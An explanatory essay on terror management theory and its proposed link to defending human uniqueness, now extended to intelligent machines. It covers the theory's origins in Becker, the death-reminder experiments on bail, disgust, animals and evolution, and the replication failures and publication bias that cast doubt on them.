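# Terror Management Theory and the Defence of Human Uniqueness Against Machines

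## What terror management theory says about death and culture

Terror management theory, from social psychology, is about how people live with the knowledge that they will die. Three American psychologists, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, set it out in 1986. They argued that much of human culture, and much of people's wish to think well of themselves, serves to control anxiety about their own death. Psychologists have since used the theory to explain religious prejudice, nationalism and harsh punishment. Some have also used it to explain why people dislike hearing that they are animals, and a few now apply it to robots and artificial intelligence.

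The proposed link between fear of death and reactions to clever machines is indirect, since a chatbot does not remind most people of death. People may stay calm about dying partly by believing that humans are more than animals, and that belief may depend on abilities such as reasoning, language and art. If so, a machine with those abilities might weaken the belief and leave people less protected from the fear of death. Either assumption could be false, and even if both are true, people might find clever machines useful and feel no threat.

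### Becker's account

The idea behind the theory came from Ernest Becker, an American cultural anthropologist whose book *The Denial of Death* (1973) won a Pulitzer Prize two months after he died. Becker described a human being as a symbolic self in an animal body that eats, excretes, reproduces and dies. He called this bodily condition creatureliness. The symbolic self has a name, a reputation and some sense of its place in history. It can think about eternity but also foresee the death of the body it depends on.

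Becker thought people cope by investing in the symbolic side. Every society offers what he called a hero system, a set of roles and standards through which a person can matter more than an animal does. A monk and a stockbroker follow different hero systems, but each can feel that some of what they did will outlast them. Becker called society "a living myth of the significance of human life". He also thought that hero systems clash because one group holds sacred what another considers false, and he blamed a good deal of war and persecution on these clashes.

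Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon came across Becker's books in 1980, while working on two questions in social psychology: why people need self-esteem, and why they find it so hard to live peacefully beside people who differ from them. Becker seemed to answer both. When the three sent a paper to *American Psychologist*, one reviewer wrote that it would be "of no interest to any psychologist, living or dead", and an editor told them that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence, which they spent the next decades collecting.

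Terror management theory holds that an animal with a strong drive to stay alive, and enough intelligence to know that it must die, lives with a permanent potential for terror. Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021), in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, say that cultural worldviews, self-esteem and close relationships keep this terror in check. A cultural worldview is a set of shared beliefs that explains what life is about, sets standards of conduct and promises some kind of immortality to those who meet them. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting those standards. Close relationships, which researchers added to the theory later, give comfort and also confirm people's worldviews and self-esteem.

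The promised immortality can be literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic. Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through something that outlasts one's body, such as children, works, a nation or humanity.

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989), the first published set of experiments on the theory, describes worldviews as "essentially socially constructed fictions" that survive only while other people keep agreeing with them. Someone who lives contentedly by other beliefs is therefore slight evidence that one's own may be wrong. Experiments can show what a belief does for the people who hold it, but not that it is a fiction, since a comforting belief may still be true. Rosenblatt and colleagues are more careful when they call anxiety control a very important function of worldviews but not the only one.

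### Three hypotheses

Researchers draw three separate predictions from this account. *What's Death Got to Do With It?* (Hart, 2019), a review of the theory's critics and rivals, presents them together.

The anxiety-buffer hypothesis is that self-esteem and faith in a worldview protect people from anxiety. If so, raising people's self-esteem should keep them calmer under threat, and undermining their self-esteem or beliefs should make them easier to frighten. In early tests, the theory's founders raised some students' self-esteem and left other students' alone. When both groups expected an electric shock, the students with raised self-esteem sweated less, as measured by the electrical response of their skin. In another test, students with raised self-esteem reported less anxiety after watching gory scenes of death on video.

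The mortality salience hypothesis is that if people rely on their beliefs to deal with death, a death reminder (an experimental prompt that makes them think of their own death) should make them rely on those beliefs more. They should rate whatever supports their worldview more favourably and whatever challenges it less favourably. Psychologists call this worldview defence. Most experiments on the theory test this hypothesis.

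The death-thought-accessibility hypothesis came later and makes the reverse prediction. If the buffer keeps thoughts of death away, damaging it should let them back in. A person who has just read an attack on their religion, or imagined the end of a close relationship, should think of death-related words more readily. Pyszczynski and colleagues add that defending the worldview should suppress those thoughts again, which would explain why people defend it.

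These hypotheses suggest different experiments with machines. A researcher can remind people of death and see whether they become harsher about a machine that does human things, or show people the machine first and count the death-related words that come to mind. Either result could occur without the other.

The theory's hypotheses also conflict with one another. The prospect of failing an exam threatens self-esteem, so it should bring thoughts of death closer to mind, and those thoughts should set off the same defences as a death reminder. Yet early studies found that exams and dental pain set off no such defences. The theory's supporters took this as a sign that death is a special threat, but Hart points out that it contradicts the theory's own logic. Other researchers later found that uncertainty about one's own life could also produce worldview defence. In 2019, Hart wrote that hardly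 anybody doubted the effect of death reminders, only whether death itself caused it. Failed replications have since cast doubt on the effect as well.

### A standard experiment, step by step

Participants usually believe they have signed up for a study of personality. They fill in some filler questionnaires and are then randomly assigned to one of two writing tasks. In the usual death reminder, they describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you" and then write down, as specifically as they can, what they think will happen to them while they are dying and once they are dead. The comparison group answers the same two questions about dental pain. Because dental pain is also unpleasant and frightening but not fatal, any later difference between the groups is less likely to be due to unpleasantness alone.

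Participants then complete a delay task, often a form about their current mood and sometimes a dull piece of reading. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used a news item about a renovated hotel, with four questions about it.

Then participants read a text that praises or attacks something they presumably believe in, and they rate both the text and its author. In an early example, the third study in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (1990), Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues gave 151 American students, who had written about either death or food, a one-page interview about the political system of the United States. The interview was favourable, mixed or hostile. On a liking scale from 3 to 27, students who had written about food gave the favourable speaker 14.4 and the hostile one 13.6, while those who had written about death gave them 17.8 and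 9.4. Liking did not depend on whether the page introduced the speaker as a Harvard professor with a Nobel Prize or as the president of the American Communist Party, so the students were reacting to what the speaker said about their country.

Researchers measure death-thought accessibility with a word puzzle instead of the ratings. In the common version, participants fill in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which can be completed as either a death-related word or a neutral one. For example, COFF_ _ can become "coffin" or "coffee", and SK_ _L can become "skull" or "skill". The score is the number of death-related answers, from zero to six.

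### Why there is a delay

The theory depends on the delay between the reminder of death and the ratings, because Pyszczynski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defence. While people are thinking about death, they deal with it directly by distracting themselves, telling themselves that they are young and healthy, or resolving to exercise more. Admiring one's country would not help at this stage, because it has no logical bearing on the problem. Once their attention has moved elsewhere, thoughts of death remain just outside awareness, still easily triggered, and the symbolic defences begin. An experimenter who asked for ratings straight away would find little, because people would still be pushing the thought aside. When researchers flash death-related words too briefly for anyone to notice, the symbolic defences are supposed to appear at once, since there is no conscious thought to push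 aside.

If this account is right, people should give few death-related answers to the word puzzle immediately after writing about death and more after a delay. Trafimow and Hughes (2012), in *Testing the Death Thought Suppression and Rebound Hypothesis*, found instead that thoughts of death became less accessible during the delay. Rife and colleagues then repeated one of their experiments in 22 laboratories across 11 countries and analysed data from about 3,400 participants. They found that writing about death brought death-related words to mind, and that the effect was stronger when the puzzle followed immediately.

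So the death reminder does make people think about death. But the claim that these thoughts are suppressed and later return looks wrong on the measure that researchers designed to detect this pattern. The 22 laboratories did not measure worldview defence, so it could still be stronger after a delay for some other reason. However, the 1990 interview study had no separate delay task. Its students answered the questions about death, read a page on the speaker's credentials and then read the interview, and their ratings still changed substantially. The theory's founders seem to have added the delay requirement to a procedure that had already produced the results they expected.

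### The judges

The best-known illustration is the first experiment by Rosenblatt and colleagues, who recruited 22 municipal court judges from a large city in the American Southwest. The judges worked through a packet of forms in their own time. For about half of them, the packet included the two questions about death, presented as a new kind of personality test. All the judges then completed a mood checklist, read a case file, and were asked to set bail for a woman charged with prostitution. The file was fictional but looked almost exactly like the ones they saw at work, and it listed a conviction six months earlier and no missed court dates.

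The judges who had written about death set it at $455 on average. The others set it at $50.

According to the theory, prostitution broke moral rules that were part of the judges' worldview, and thinking about death made the judges more willing to punish it. The mood checklist showed no difference between the groups, which counts against the simpler explanation that the questions had put some judges in a bad mood. Judges were also a shrewd choice of participants, because their training should have protected them from this sort of influence.

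The experiment is weak evidence, though. With roughly eleven judges in each group, two or three very high figures could account for much of the gap. The test statistic was 4.70, not far above the 4.35 or so needed to meet the conventional threshold. The comparison judges had also answered no extra questions, whether about dental pain or any other subject. A later experiment in the same paper, with 36 students, dealt with part of this problem. Students who wrote about death set bail at $474, against $220 for those who wrote about eating and $290 for those who wrote nothing, so writing itself was evidently not the cause. But eating is a pleasant subject, so the comparison could not show that death has a greater effect than other unpleasant subjects.

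Two of the follow-up experiments reveal more about the theory than the experiment with judges. Among students who disapproved of prostitution, a death reminder raised the average bail they set from $78 to $414. Among those who were relatively tolerant of it, the averages were $118 without the reminder and $146 with it, which was not a reliable difference. In the second experiment, students who had written about death proposed an average reward of $3,476 for a woman who had helped the police catch a violent mugger, while the other students proposed $1,112. People apparently defend the worldview they actually hold, through rewards as well as punishment. If this also applies to attitudes toward machines, a death reminder should have little effect on someone who never cared whether humans were special.

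### A future that humans write

The theory's founders explain symbolic immortality with examples such as families, nations and the memories of others. Humanity as a whole is easy to add. A person with no children and no fame may still take comfort in the thought that humanity will continue. How much comfort may depend on whether the future is human-authored, meaning that human choices set its main course, or whether AI systems set that course by acting in humans' place.

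People can want humans rather than machines to shape the future for reasons unrelated to death. They may distrust the machines, value self-government, or feel that a discovery means less when no person made it. Terror management theory suggests that this wish also helps to keep death out of mind, a motive hardly anyone would give as their own.

That suggestion holds only if death reminders make people draw a sharper line between humans and animals, as some experiments have reported, and if this effect extends to machines, which have no flesh and do not die. Even then, no experiment can settle whether people would have any reason to stop wanting a human-authored future if that desire came from the fear of death.

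## Why resemblance to animals is thought to threaten people

Terror management theorists think people dislike hearing that they are animals because animals die. They argue that people work hard every day to hide their creatureliness, the bodily side of human life that Becker described. Earth in Transition's *I Am Not an Animal!*, a shortened version of the introduction to the best-known paper on the subject, gives everyday examples. People wash off their own smell and put on perfume, excrete behind closed doors, and call the cow on their plate "beef". They can also give the body a meaning that no animal's body has instead of hiding it, as when they connect sex with love and marriage. In *A Body of Terror* (2012), Jamie Goldenberg, an American psychologist who led much of the research on this idea, treats both concealment and symbolic meaning as ways of keeping death out of mind.

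People are animals, and animals die and rot. According to terror management theory, anything that stresses people's likeness to animals therefore reminds them of their own death. When death is already close to mind, people should then want more distance from animals than usual.

Experiments that remind people of death and then measure whether they distance themselves from animals test the last step in this chain. To test the earlier step, that resemblance to animals brings death to mind, an experimenter must emphasise the resemblance and then count the death-related words people produce. A few researchers have also tested whether asserting one's humanity reduces the number of these words again, as it should if the assertion works as a defence.

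Experiments on "distance from animals" measure at least three things: disgust at bodies and what comes out of them, belief in human uniqueness (the factual claim that humans have capacities nothing else has), and low regard for animals. A person can have one without the others. A nurse who no longer minds blood may still think that only humans can reason. A vegetarian may think so too, and take it as a reason to treat animals better.

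The argument also requires that animals seem to die without leaving anything behind. Goldenberg and her co-authors admit that people in some cultures feel close to nature and do not hold themselves apart from it. They answer that such cultures usually give nature a supernatural significance, and that people do not mind counting themselves among animals whose souls outlive their bodies.

This is a sensible refinement, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory then fits both cultures that separate humans from animals and cultures that join them. It explains opposite customs for the body in the same way. People in parts of Central Africa cut scars into their faces and people in the West pay to hide blemishes, and the theory interprets both practices as raising the body above nature. If the point about souls is right, people who believe that animals have immortal souls should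 find their own likeness to animals less threatening than people who do not, which researchers could test.

### Disgust

In the first of two experiments in *I am not an animal* (Goldenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues, 2001), some participants wrote about their own death and others about watching television. After a delay, they all filled in a questionnaire about how disgusting they found various things. The experimenters left out its questions about corpses and other reminders of death because these would have made both groups think about death.

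The participants who had written about death reported more disgust at body products and at animals. *Animal-Nature Disgust*, a chapter in a university textbook, shows the results for all seven kinds of disgust in the questionnaire. The difference for food was close to statistical significance. There was no significant difference for the other four kinds: hygiene, sex, wounds and other breaches of the skin, and contamination by touch.

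This pattern is odd for the theory, because sex and open wounds seem to remind people that they are animals at least as much as a rat does. The theory's supporters often use sex as their main example. Goldenberg and colleagues suggested that some of the questions measured moral revulsion or distaste, and that the questions about wounds might have made people think consciously about death again. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

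The comparison subject, television, is pleasant or neutral, so the extra disgust might have come from any unpleasant thought, not thoughts of death in particular. In *The Effects of Mortality Salience on Disgust Sensitivity Among University Students*, Bassett and Sonntag (2010) added a group who wrote about uncertainty. They tested 229 people: 137 university students, 48 older adults and 44 students at a college for the funeral trade. Earlier research had found the last two groups less anxious about death than university students.

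The death reminder made no reliable difference on Bassett and Sonntag's main measure, twelve questions about food, animals and body products, or on the body-product questions alone. It did raise disgust on the four questions about animals. On a scale from 0 to 16, people who had written about death averaged 8.8, compared with 7.7 for those who had written about uncertainty and 7.8 for those who had written about television. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Bassett and Sonntag found it after their main measure had shown no reliable effect. They had good reason to look there, since the 2001 experiment had pointed to the same questions. The increase was much the same among the older adults and funeral students as among the university students, which is a little surprising if those groups really are more at peace with death.

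Even a solid effect on these questions would be weak evidence that resemblance to animals threatens people. The animals in them are rats, cockroaches, maggots and earthworms, and a person can find a maggot revolting without worrying about being like one. Disgust probably evolved to keep people away from disease. Bassett and Sonntag cite a large online survey in which people found pictures that suggested infection, such as a cut with pus, more disgusting than pictures that didn't, such as a clean cut. Thinking about death may increase disgust simply by making people warier of germs.

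Against this, Goldenberg and colleagues argued that disgust rose in their experiment only when people had been thinking about something else since the death reminder, whereas a practical worry about infection should raise it immediately. But this answer depends on the theory's account of what happens during the delay, and the results from 22 laboratories described earlier cast doubt on that account. An experiment by other researchers in rural Costa Rica found that a death reminder had no effect on disgust. It was not a close repetition, however, because its interviewers asked the questions aloud and kept the ones about death.

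### The two essays

The second experiment by Goldenberg and colleagues deals more directly with belief in human uniqueness. This time the comparison group wrote about dental pain. Each participant then read an essay, supposedly by a student, that described either how much humans resemble other animals or how humans are unique. Participants rated, on nine-point scales, how much they thought they would like the author, how intelligent and how knowledgeable the author seemed, how well informed the opinion was, how much they agreed with it, and how true they thought it was. The experimenters averaged the six ratings.

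People who had written about death preferred the essay on uniqueness to the essay on similarity, while those who had written about dental pain had no preference.

Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) failed to reproduce the result with a larger group. Their paper, *Are we truly special and unique?*, reports that only 20 people in the original experiment read the essay on uniqueness, about ten for each writing task. Those who had written about dental pain gave it 5.8 on average, and those who had written about death gave it about 7.1. The difference of roughly 1.3 points equals 1.13 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individual answers vary), which is very large for an experiment of this kind. With so few people, however, the data were compatible with anything from 0.17 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice, to 2.07.

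People reminded of death also rated the essay that was flattering to humans higher than the dental-pain group did, but they did not rate the essay stressing our likeness to animals reliably lower. If that likeness is what frightens people, the death reminder should have lowered their ratings of the second essay.

This result closely resembles the earlier experiment in which American students, after thinking about death, warmed to a speaker who praised the United States. If thinking about death makes people favour praise of any group they belong to, whether a nation or humanity, that would explain the result without any role for bodies, decay or animals. However, with about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in ratings of the other essay, and agreeing that humans are unique is itself one way of distancing oneself from animals. An essay that praised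 humans without mentioning animals would help decide between these explanations. If people liked it just as much after a death reminder, that would suggest the effect doesn't depend on the comparison with animals.

The ratings also measure more than belief, since only two of the six questions are about whether the essay is right. A reader who finds its author charming and clever can raise the average without being more convinced that humans are unique.

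Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same pair of essays with more people in a Chinese study, *Death and beauty*. They mainly wanted to know whether thoughts of death make people judge their own bodies by appearance, and found that they did. In their third experiment, 165 students wrote about death or pain, completed a mood form, and then read one of the essays and rated it on seven-point scales. The essay on uniqueness scored 4.81 and the essay on similarity 3.86.

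The students as a whole preferred the essay that said humans are unique, and this is the only significant effect Gao and colleagues report on these ratings. They report no effect of the death reminder, and no sign that it widened the gap between the essays. They nonetheless took the ratings as support for the idea that death reminders make people affirm human uniqueness. But people might well prefer to hear that humans are unique even when they aren't thinking about death.

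### Whether the likeness brings death to mind

The rest of the argument assumes that likeness to animals makes people think of death, but none of these experiments shows this. Cox, Goldenberg and colleagues tested the assumption in *Disgust, Creatureliness, and the Accessibility of Death Related Thoughts* (2007), using the same two essays. Participants read one of them, looked at either disgusting or neutral photographs, and then did the word puzzle, this time with five possible death-related answers.

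The disgusting photographs led to more words about death. But the photographs were extreme, and a gruesome picture can suggest death without making viewers think of themselves as animals.

The follow-up experiment is more informative because it used a milder prompt. Participants read an essay on either human resemblance to animals or human uniqueness. Some then answered the questions from the disgust questionnaire, and others answered questions about public speaking, which makes many people anxious without disgusting them. People who had read that humans resemble animals and then answered the disgust questions produced the most death-related words. Among those who had read about human uniqueness, people who answered the disgust questions produced no more death-related words than the public-speaking group.

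This is some of the better evidence for the theory. The same unpleasant questions apparently led to thoughts of death when people had just read that they were animals, but not when they had read that they were something more. A general liking for praise would not easily explain that result in a word puzzle.

But the experiment also shows a limit of the theory. Among the people who had answered questions about public speaking, the essay they read made no difference, so being told that humans are animals did not bring death to mind unless something disgusting was also involved. The likeness may be disturbing when people are already thinking about blood and excrement, and harmless when they are watching a film about clever crows. If so, the fact that animals die is not enough to explain why likeness to them would remind people of their own death. Much of the threat would come from particular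 facts about bodies, and much less from the general idea that humans and animals belong together.

### Evolution and purpose

The theory of evolution is the most familiar form of the idea that people resemble other animals. In *Death and Science*, Tracy, Hart and Martens (2011) asked whether reminders of death turn people against evolution and towards intelligent design, the view that living things are too complex to have arisen without a designer. Proponents of intelligent design present it as science rather than religion, although it has no scientific support, so people can find it attractive without thinking of themselves as religious.

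In the first study, 122 psychology students wrote about death or dental pain. They then read two 174-word passages, one by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins and one by Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design. Students who had written about death rated Behe and his theory 0.40 standard deviations more favourably than those who had written about dental pain. Writing about death did not change ratings of Dawkins and evolution.

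The next two studies found the reverse. Among 352 students from 179 universities, a death reminder lowered ratings of Dawkins and evolution by 0.24 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on ratings of Behe. Among 832 American adults aged 18 to 75, it lowered ratings of Dawkins and evolution by 0.30 standard deviations, again with no reliable change for Behe. The third study's two passages were identical except for the name of the theory and its supposed author, so style cannot explain its result. Neither religious belief nor education made people more or less prone to the effect.

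Tracy and colleagues think that psychology students are reluctant to criticise evolution while taking part in psychological research, and so expressed the same motive by praising its rival. They had predicted this for the first study. But a theory that allows either rating to change has two chances of being right, so a sceptic would want to know in advance which rating will change in a given group.

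In the fourth study, the researchers examined what people are looking for when they react this way. They had 269 psychology students write about death or dental pain, and then gave half of them a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan argued that people can find meaning in trying to understand the natural origins of life, and that even if humans are "merely matter", they can have a purpose, though they must work it out for themselves. Each student then read either Behe or Dawkins.

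The death reminder had no significant effect on students who had not read Sagan, though their ratings of Behe rose slightly. It made students who had read Sagan less favourable to Behe and intelligent design, by 0.64 standard deviations. Ratings of Dawkins rose a little, but not reliably. The pattern also reversed in a fifth study, of 99 people from natural-science courses and a science library, for whom evolution was presumably part of a worldview they already valued.

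People seem to have been put off evolution by the impression that it makes life pointless, rather than by their likeness to animals. Readers of Sagan's passage still came from the same natural processes as every other living thing, and would still die, so the likeness should have gone on troubling them if it had been the problem. Instead, once the passage offered them a point to life, they no longer needed an alternative to evolution. Tracy and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and describe the motive as a search for meaning and purpose.

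Researchers who prefer the creatureliness account can interpret the passage differently. In *When sex doesn't sell to men*, Lee, Heflick and colleagues (2017) cite this study as evidence that people distance themselves from their animal side, and say that the effect disappeared when evolution was paired with a unique advantage for humans. On that reading, Sagan's readers kept their special place through science, because only humans can investigate where they came from. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is right, because the passage offered both a purpose and a distinctively human activity.

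Intelligent design is also a strange choice for people who want to distance themselves from animals, because its supporters believe a designer was responsible for all life, including apes and beetles. Its appeal is the belief that someone meant humans to exist. That could matter a great deal to people who fear dying for nothing, even if they don't mind being apes.

### Making one's own group more human

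Other experiments examine whether people see their own nation or group as more human than others. Few people will say outright that foreigners are less than human, so psychologists usually measure this indirectly. Vaes, Leyens and colleagues (2012) explain in *We are human, they are not* that people see some emotions, such as fear, anger and joy, as shared with animals, and others, such as hope and regret, as purely human. In many studies, people attribute more of the purely human emotions, including unpleasant ones, to their own group than to others.

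*We Are People* (Vaes, Heflick and Goldenberg, 2010) reports three studies, two with Italians and one with Americans. In all three, participants saw their own group as more human after a reminder of death. In the American study, describing one's own group in this way also made thoughts of death less accessible. If those thoughts had stayed just as accessible, there would be little reason to call asserting one's humanity a defence against them.

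However, the measure can be interpreted in two ways. Traits such as refinement, rationality and moral sensibility set humans apart from animals. Other traits, such as warmth, emotional depth and curiosity, seem central to being human but are not thought of as exclusive to humans. A death reminder might lead Italians to claim more of the first set because doing so distances them from animals, or because they draw self-esteem from those traits.

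Vaes, Bain and Bastian (2014) therefore tested Australians, whose sense of who they are depends more on warmth and similar traits than on refinement. After a death reminder, they credited their own group with more of the warm and emotional traits, but not with more of the traits that distinguish humans from animals. The researchers concluded that people defend themselves by strengthening the humanness of their social identity, and that distancing themselves from animals cannot be the whole defence. The result fits the original theory well, since people turned to what their own culture values, but it fits much less well with the idea that resemblance to animals is the threat.

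Sharp (2019), in *The Gift of Humanity*, asked white Americans directly how human they considered various groups. Reminding them of death raised their ratings of Americans, as expected, but also of other groups. In a second study, Sharp removed the participants' own group and groups associated with it from the list, and the reminder made no difference. Sharp argues that participants in the first study had wanted to rate Americans higher, and that this also raised their ratings of the groups listed with them. That is possible, and if people simply wanted to rate humans in general higher, the reminder should have raised ratings in the second study too.

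### Low regard for animals

Wanting to be unlike animals might also make people think badly of them. Ruth Beatson and Michael Halloran of La Trobe University in Australia tested this in a 2007 experiment, which Jarrett (2007) summarises in *Animals*. Some students described what would happen to them physically when they died. Some watched a video about chimpanzees' reproductive behaviour and thought about how similar it was to human sex. Others did both.

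Students who had done both reported the most negative attitudes to animals, but only if they had low self-esteem. This is consistent with the theory's claim that self-esteem protects people from anxiety about death.

The other results do not fit the chain well. Students who thought about death without watching the chimpanzees became more positive about animals, which is hard to explain if a death reminder alone makes people want distance from them. Students who watched the chimpanzees without thinking about death also became more positive, even though they had just spent several minutes considering their likeness to apes.

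*The Evil Animal*, a paper by Uri Lifshin and colleagues, linked reminders of death to greater support for killing animals among American college students (reported in Medical Xpress, 2017). Lifshin told PsyPost that a boost to self-esteem could reduce this support, which suggests that approving of the killing had given people some sense of power or worth. But a hunter can feel powerful while still seeing humans as animals, so support for killing animals does not show that people deny being animals themselves.

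Not everyone responds to thoughts of death with hostility. *To Protect or to Kill?* reports that the effect depends on how far people base their self-worth on caring for the environment. The general theory would predict this, because it holds that people cling to the values they already have, and for some people those include protecting animals. One of the paper's experiments had separate questions about superiority and similarity, so participants could agree both that humans "have a higher status compared to other animals" and that humans and animals are alike.

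Many writers on the subject move from the denial that humans are animals to the exploitation of animals without noticing that these are separate. Marino and Mountain, in *Denial of Death and the Relationship between Humans and Other Animals*, argue that people who fear death deny that they are animals, come to see animals as inferior, and therefore exploit them. Each step might happen, but each needs its own evidence. A farmer can exploit animals for money without fearing that he resembles them, and plenty of people who firmly believe in human uniqueness give money to animal shelters.

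Marino and Mountain cite a 2012 study by Brock Bastian and colleagues, which found that people were less biased against animals when a text compared animals to humans than when it compared humans to animals. The likeness is the same in both cases, so it can't alone explain the difference in regard. Someone who feared being like a creature that dies should be equally uneasy with either comparison. Someone who cared about rank would be more uneasy with the second, because it lowers the reader's rank, while the first raises the animal's.

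## How well the death-reminder findings have replicated

### The uniqueness essay in Barcelona

The two-essay experiment comes closest to showing that thoughts of death make people want to be unique among animals, but its main result rests on about 20 people. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated it with 128 psychology students at the University of Barcelona. They translated the essay on human uniqueness into Spanish and attributed it to an honours student at a Catalan university. They left out the essay on likeness to animals because the original experiment had found no reliable effect on it. Otherwise, they followed the original procedure.

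Students who had written about death rated the essay 5.84 out of 9 on average, and those who had written about dental pain rated it 5.67. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original study. On the two questions about whether the essay was right, those who had written about death agreed with it 0.36 points more and thought it 0.13 points truer, but differences of that size could easily be chance.

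The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Barcelona ratings were about 20 times more likely if death reminders have no effect than if the effect is roughly as large as the original 2001 experiment suggested, which is strong evidence against an effect that large. The ratio fell to 2.6 when the researchers compared "no effect" with a hypothesis that gave more weight to small effects, so the ratings are only weak evidence against a modest effect.

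Reviewers of the paper suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being unique, or might fear death less. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues reply that their students rated the essay almost identically to the American dental-pain group, whose rating was 5.80. The essay evidently appealed to both groups equally, but the ratings don't show how much Spanish students fear death. The researchers acknowledge that they did not register their plans before collecting the data, but the journal agreed to publish the paper before its reviewers saw the results, so publication did not depend on whether the replication succeeded.

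The average effect across the two experiments, weighted by precision, is about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. This estimate is probably too high, because a journal would have been less likely to publish the original experiment if it had found no effect. The Chinese experiment with the same pair of essays reported no effect of a death reminder on the ratings either.

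### Bias in the published experiments

The wider literature once looked much stronger than this. In 2010, Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments with death reminders and found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving the reminder and responding as the theory predicts. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. They saw no sign of publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones.

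Later researchers who examined the same experiments disagreed. Yen and Cheng (2013) found signs of bias, at least among the experiments of one American team, which consistently reported larger effects than other researchers. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues examined how the results varied with the size of the experiment. Small experiments give erratic results, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If those with weak results go unpublished, the remaining small experiments will show larger effects than the big ones, and the 277 experiments had this pattern. Results that only just passed the threshold for statistical significance were also the most common. A statistical model that adjusts for unpublished results lowered the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.22.

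Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues point out that larger effects in small experiments do not prove bias. They could also arise if, for example, researchers use fewer participants when they have a powerful procedure. The corrected average is still above zero, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.30.

### How many people an experiment needs

The corrected figure can be used to work out how likely an experiment was to detect the effect. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference of 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations, so a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a difference of about 0.45.

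The usual statistical test divides the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. If the true difference is 0.45 standard deviations and each group has *n* people, the expected result is about 0.45 × √(*n*/2). With ten people per group that is 1.0, but a result must exceed 2.1 to count as significant, and only about 16% of studies would reach that. With 64 people per group the expected result is 2.5 and the threshold is 2.0, so about 72% of studies would get a significant result. An 80% chance requires about 79 people per group, or 158 in all.

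On these assumptions, the Barcelona team had more than a one in four chance of missing a real effect, so their failure to find one does not settle whether it exists. But the original experiment had only about a one in six chance of finding it. With ten people per group, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.45, an experiment that small can produce a significant result only when the measured difference is at least twice the true one.

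The original study was not unusually small. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) calculate that the typical experiment reviewed in 2010 had about 23 people in each condition. Roughly a third of experiments that size would detect a true difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Published experiments have succeeded far more often than that, which suggests that many failures went unpublished, or that researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

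### Larger tests of worldview defence

Psychologists have since run larger experiments and preregistered them, which means publicly recording their plans in advance so that it is harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Most of these experiments measure patriotism rather than belief in human uniqueness. They are still relevant to the uniqueness essay because it also praises a group its readers belong to, and because they use the same writing task and similar ratings.

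The best-known replication project is Many Labs 4, which tested whether replications do better when the original researchers help to design them. Some laboratories followed the original authors' advice and others designed their own procedures. They all tested a 1994 finding that reminding Americans of death increases their preference for writers who praise the United States over writers who criticise it. The first report, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), covered 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants. The effect did not appear with or without expert advice, so the project could not show whether the advice had helped. The version published in 2022 kept the same conclusion in its title.

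Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, the last of them a founder of the theory, replied in 2020 that the project had departed from its preregistered plan when deciding which data to include, and might have missed a real effect as a result. The complaint has some merit, since a plan protects against wishful analysis only if researchers follow it. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, another team then reanalysed the data in many ways, varying both the rules for including participants and the statistical assumptions. They found evidence against an effect in most versions. The choice of data affects the strength of the result, but it does not seem to be hiding a robust effect.

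Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 100 Norwegian students sat in soundproofed booths, wrote about either death or toothache, and later rated essays for and against Norway. They also rated essays about how the country should respond to a terrorist attack, one favouring open debate and civil rights and the other favouring surveillance and control. Sætrevik and Sjåstad added these because patriotism is an ambiguous measure. People who feel threatened may turn against outsiders for reasons unrelated to their own beliefs, whereas support for democratic rights is a Norwegian value that involves no hostility to foreigners. The students strongly preferred the patriotic and democratic essays, and writing about death changed neither preference.

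In the second experiment, 784 Americans took part online. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of an anti-American essay from their rating of a pro-American one. The gap averaged 1.15 points among people who had written about death and 1.17 among those who had written about toothache. With this many people, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a quarter of the average effect reported in 2010. Conservative participants were more patriotic than liberal ones, but the death reminder did not affect them more strongly. This counts against the claim that people defend their own worldview, which the early experiments on bail had seemed to support.

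Other replication attempts have also failed. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled a set of failed replications and found that the average effect did not differ reliably from zero, either across all measured outcomes or for ratings of the anti-national essay alone. They had not set out to disprove the theory, and they say the cause may lie in their methods, in online recruitment, or in changes in society. In 2021, Simon Schindler and two colleagues also failed to find the effect in three experiments with established measures.

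Schindler later worked with Burke, who had led the favourable 2010 review, on the more specific idea that death reminders make people follow whichever social norm they have just been thinking about. For example, someone reminded of death would become more generous after reading about generosity and more punitive after reading about justice. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2023) corrected for publication bias and got estimates between −0.36 and 0.15 standard deviations, several of them indistinguishable from zero. They called for large, preregistered experiments before anyone relies on the idea.

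### Correcting for unpublished failures

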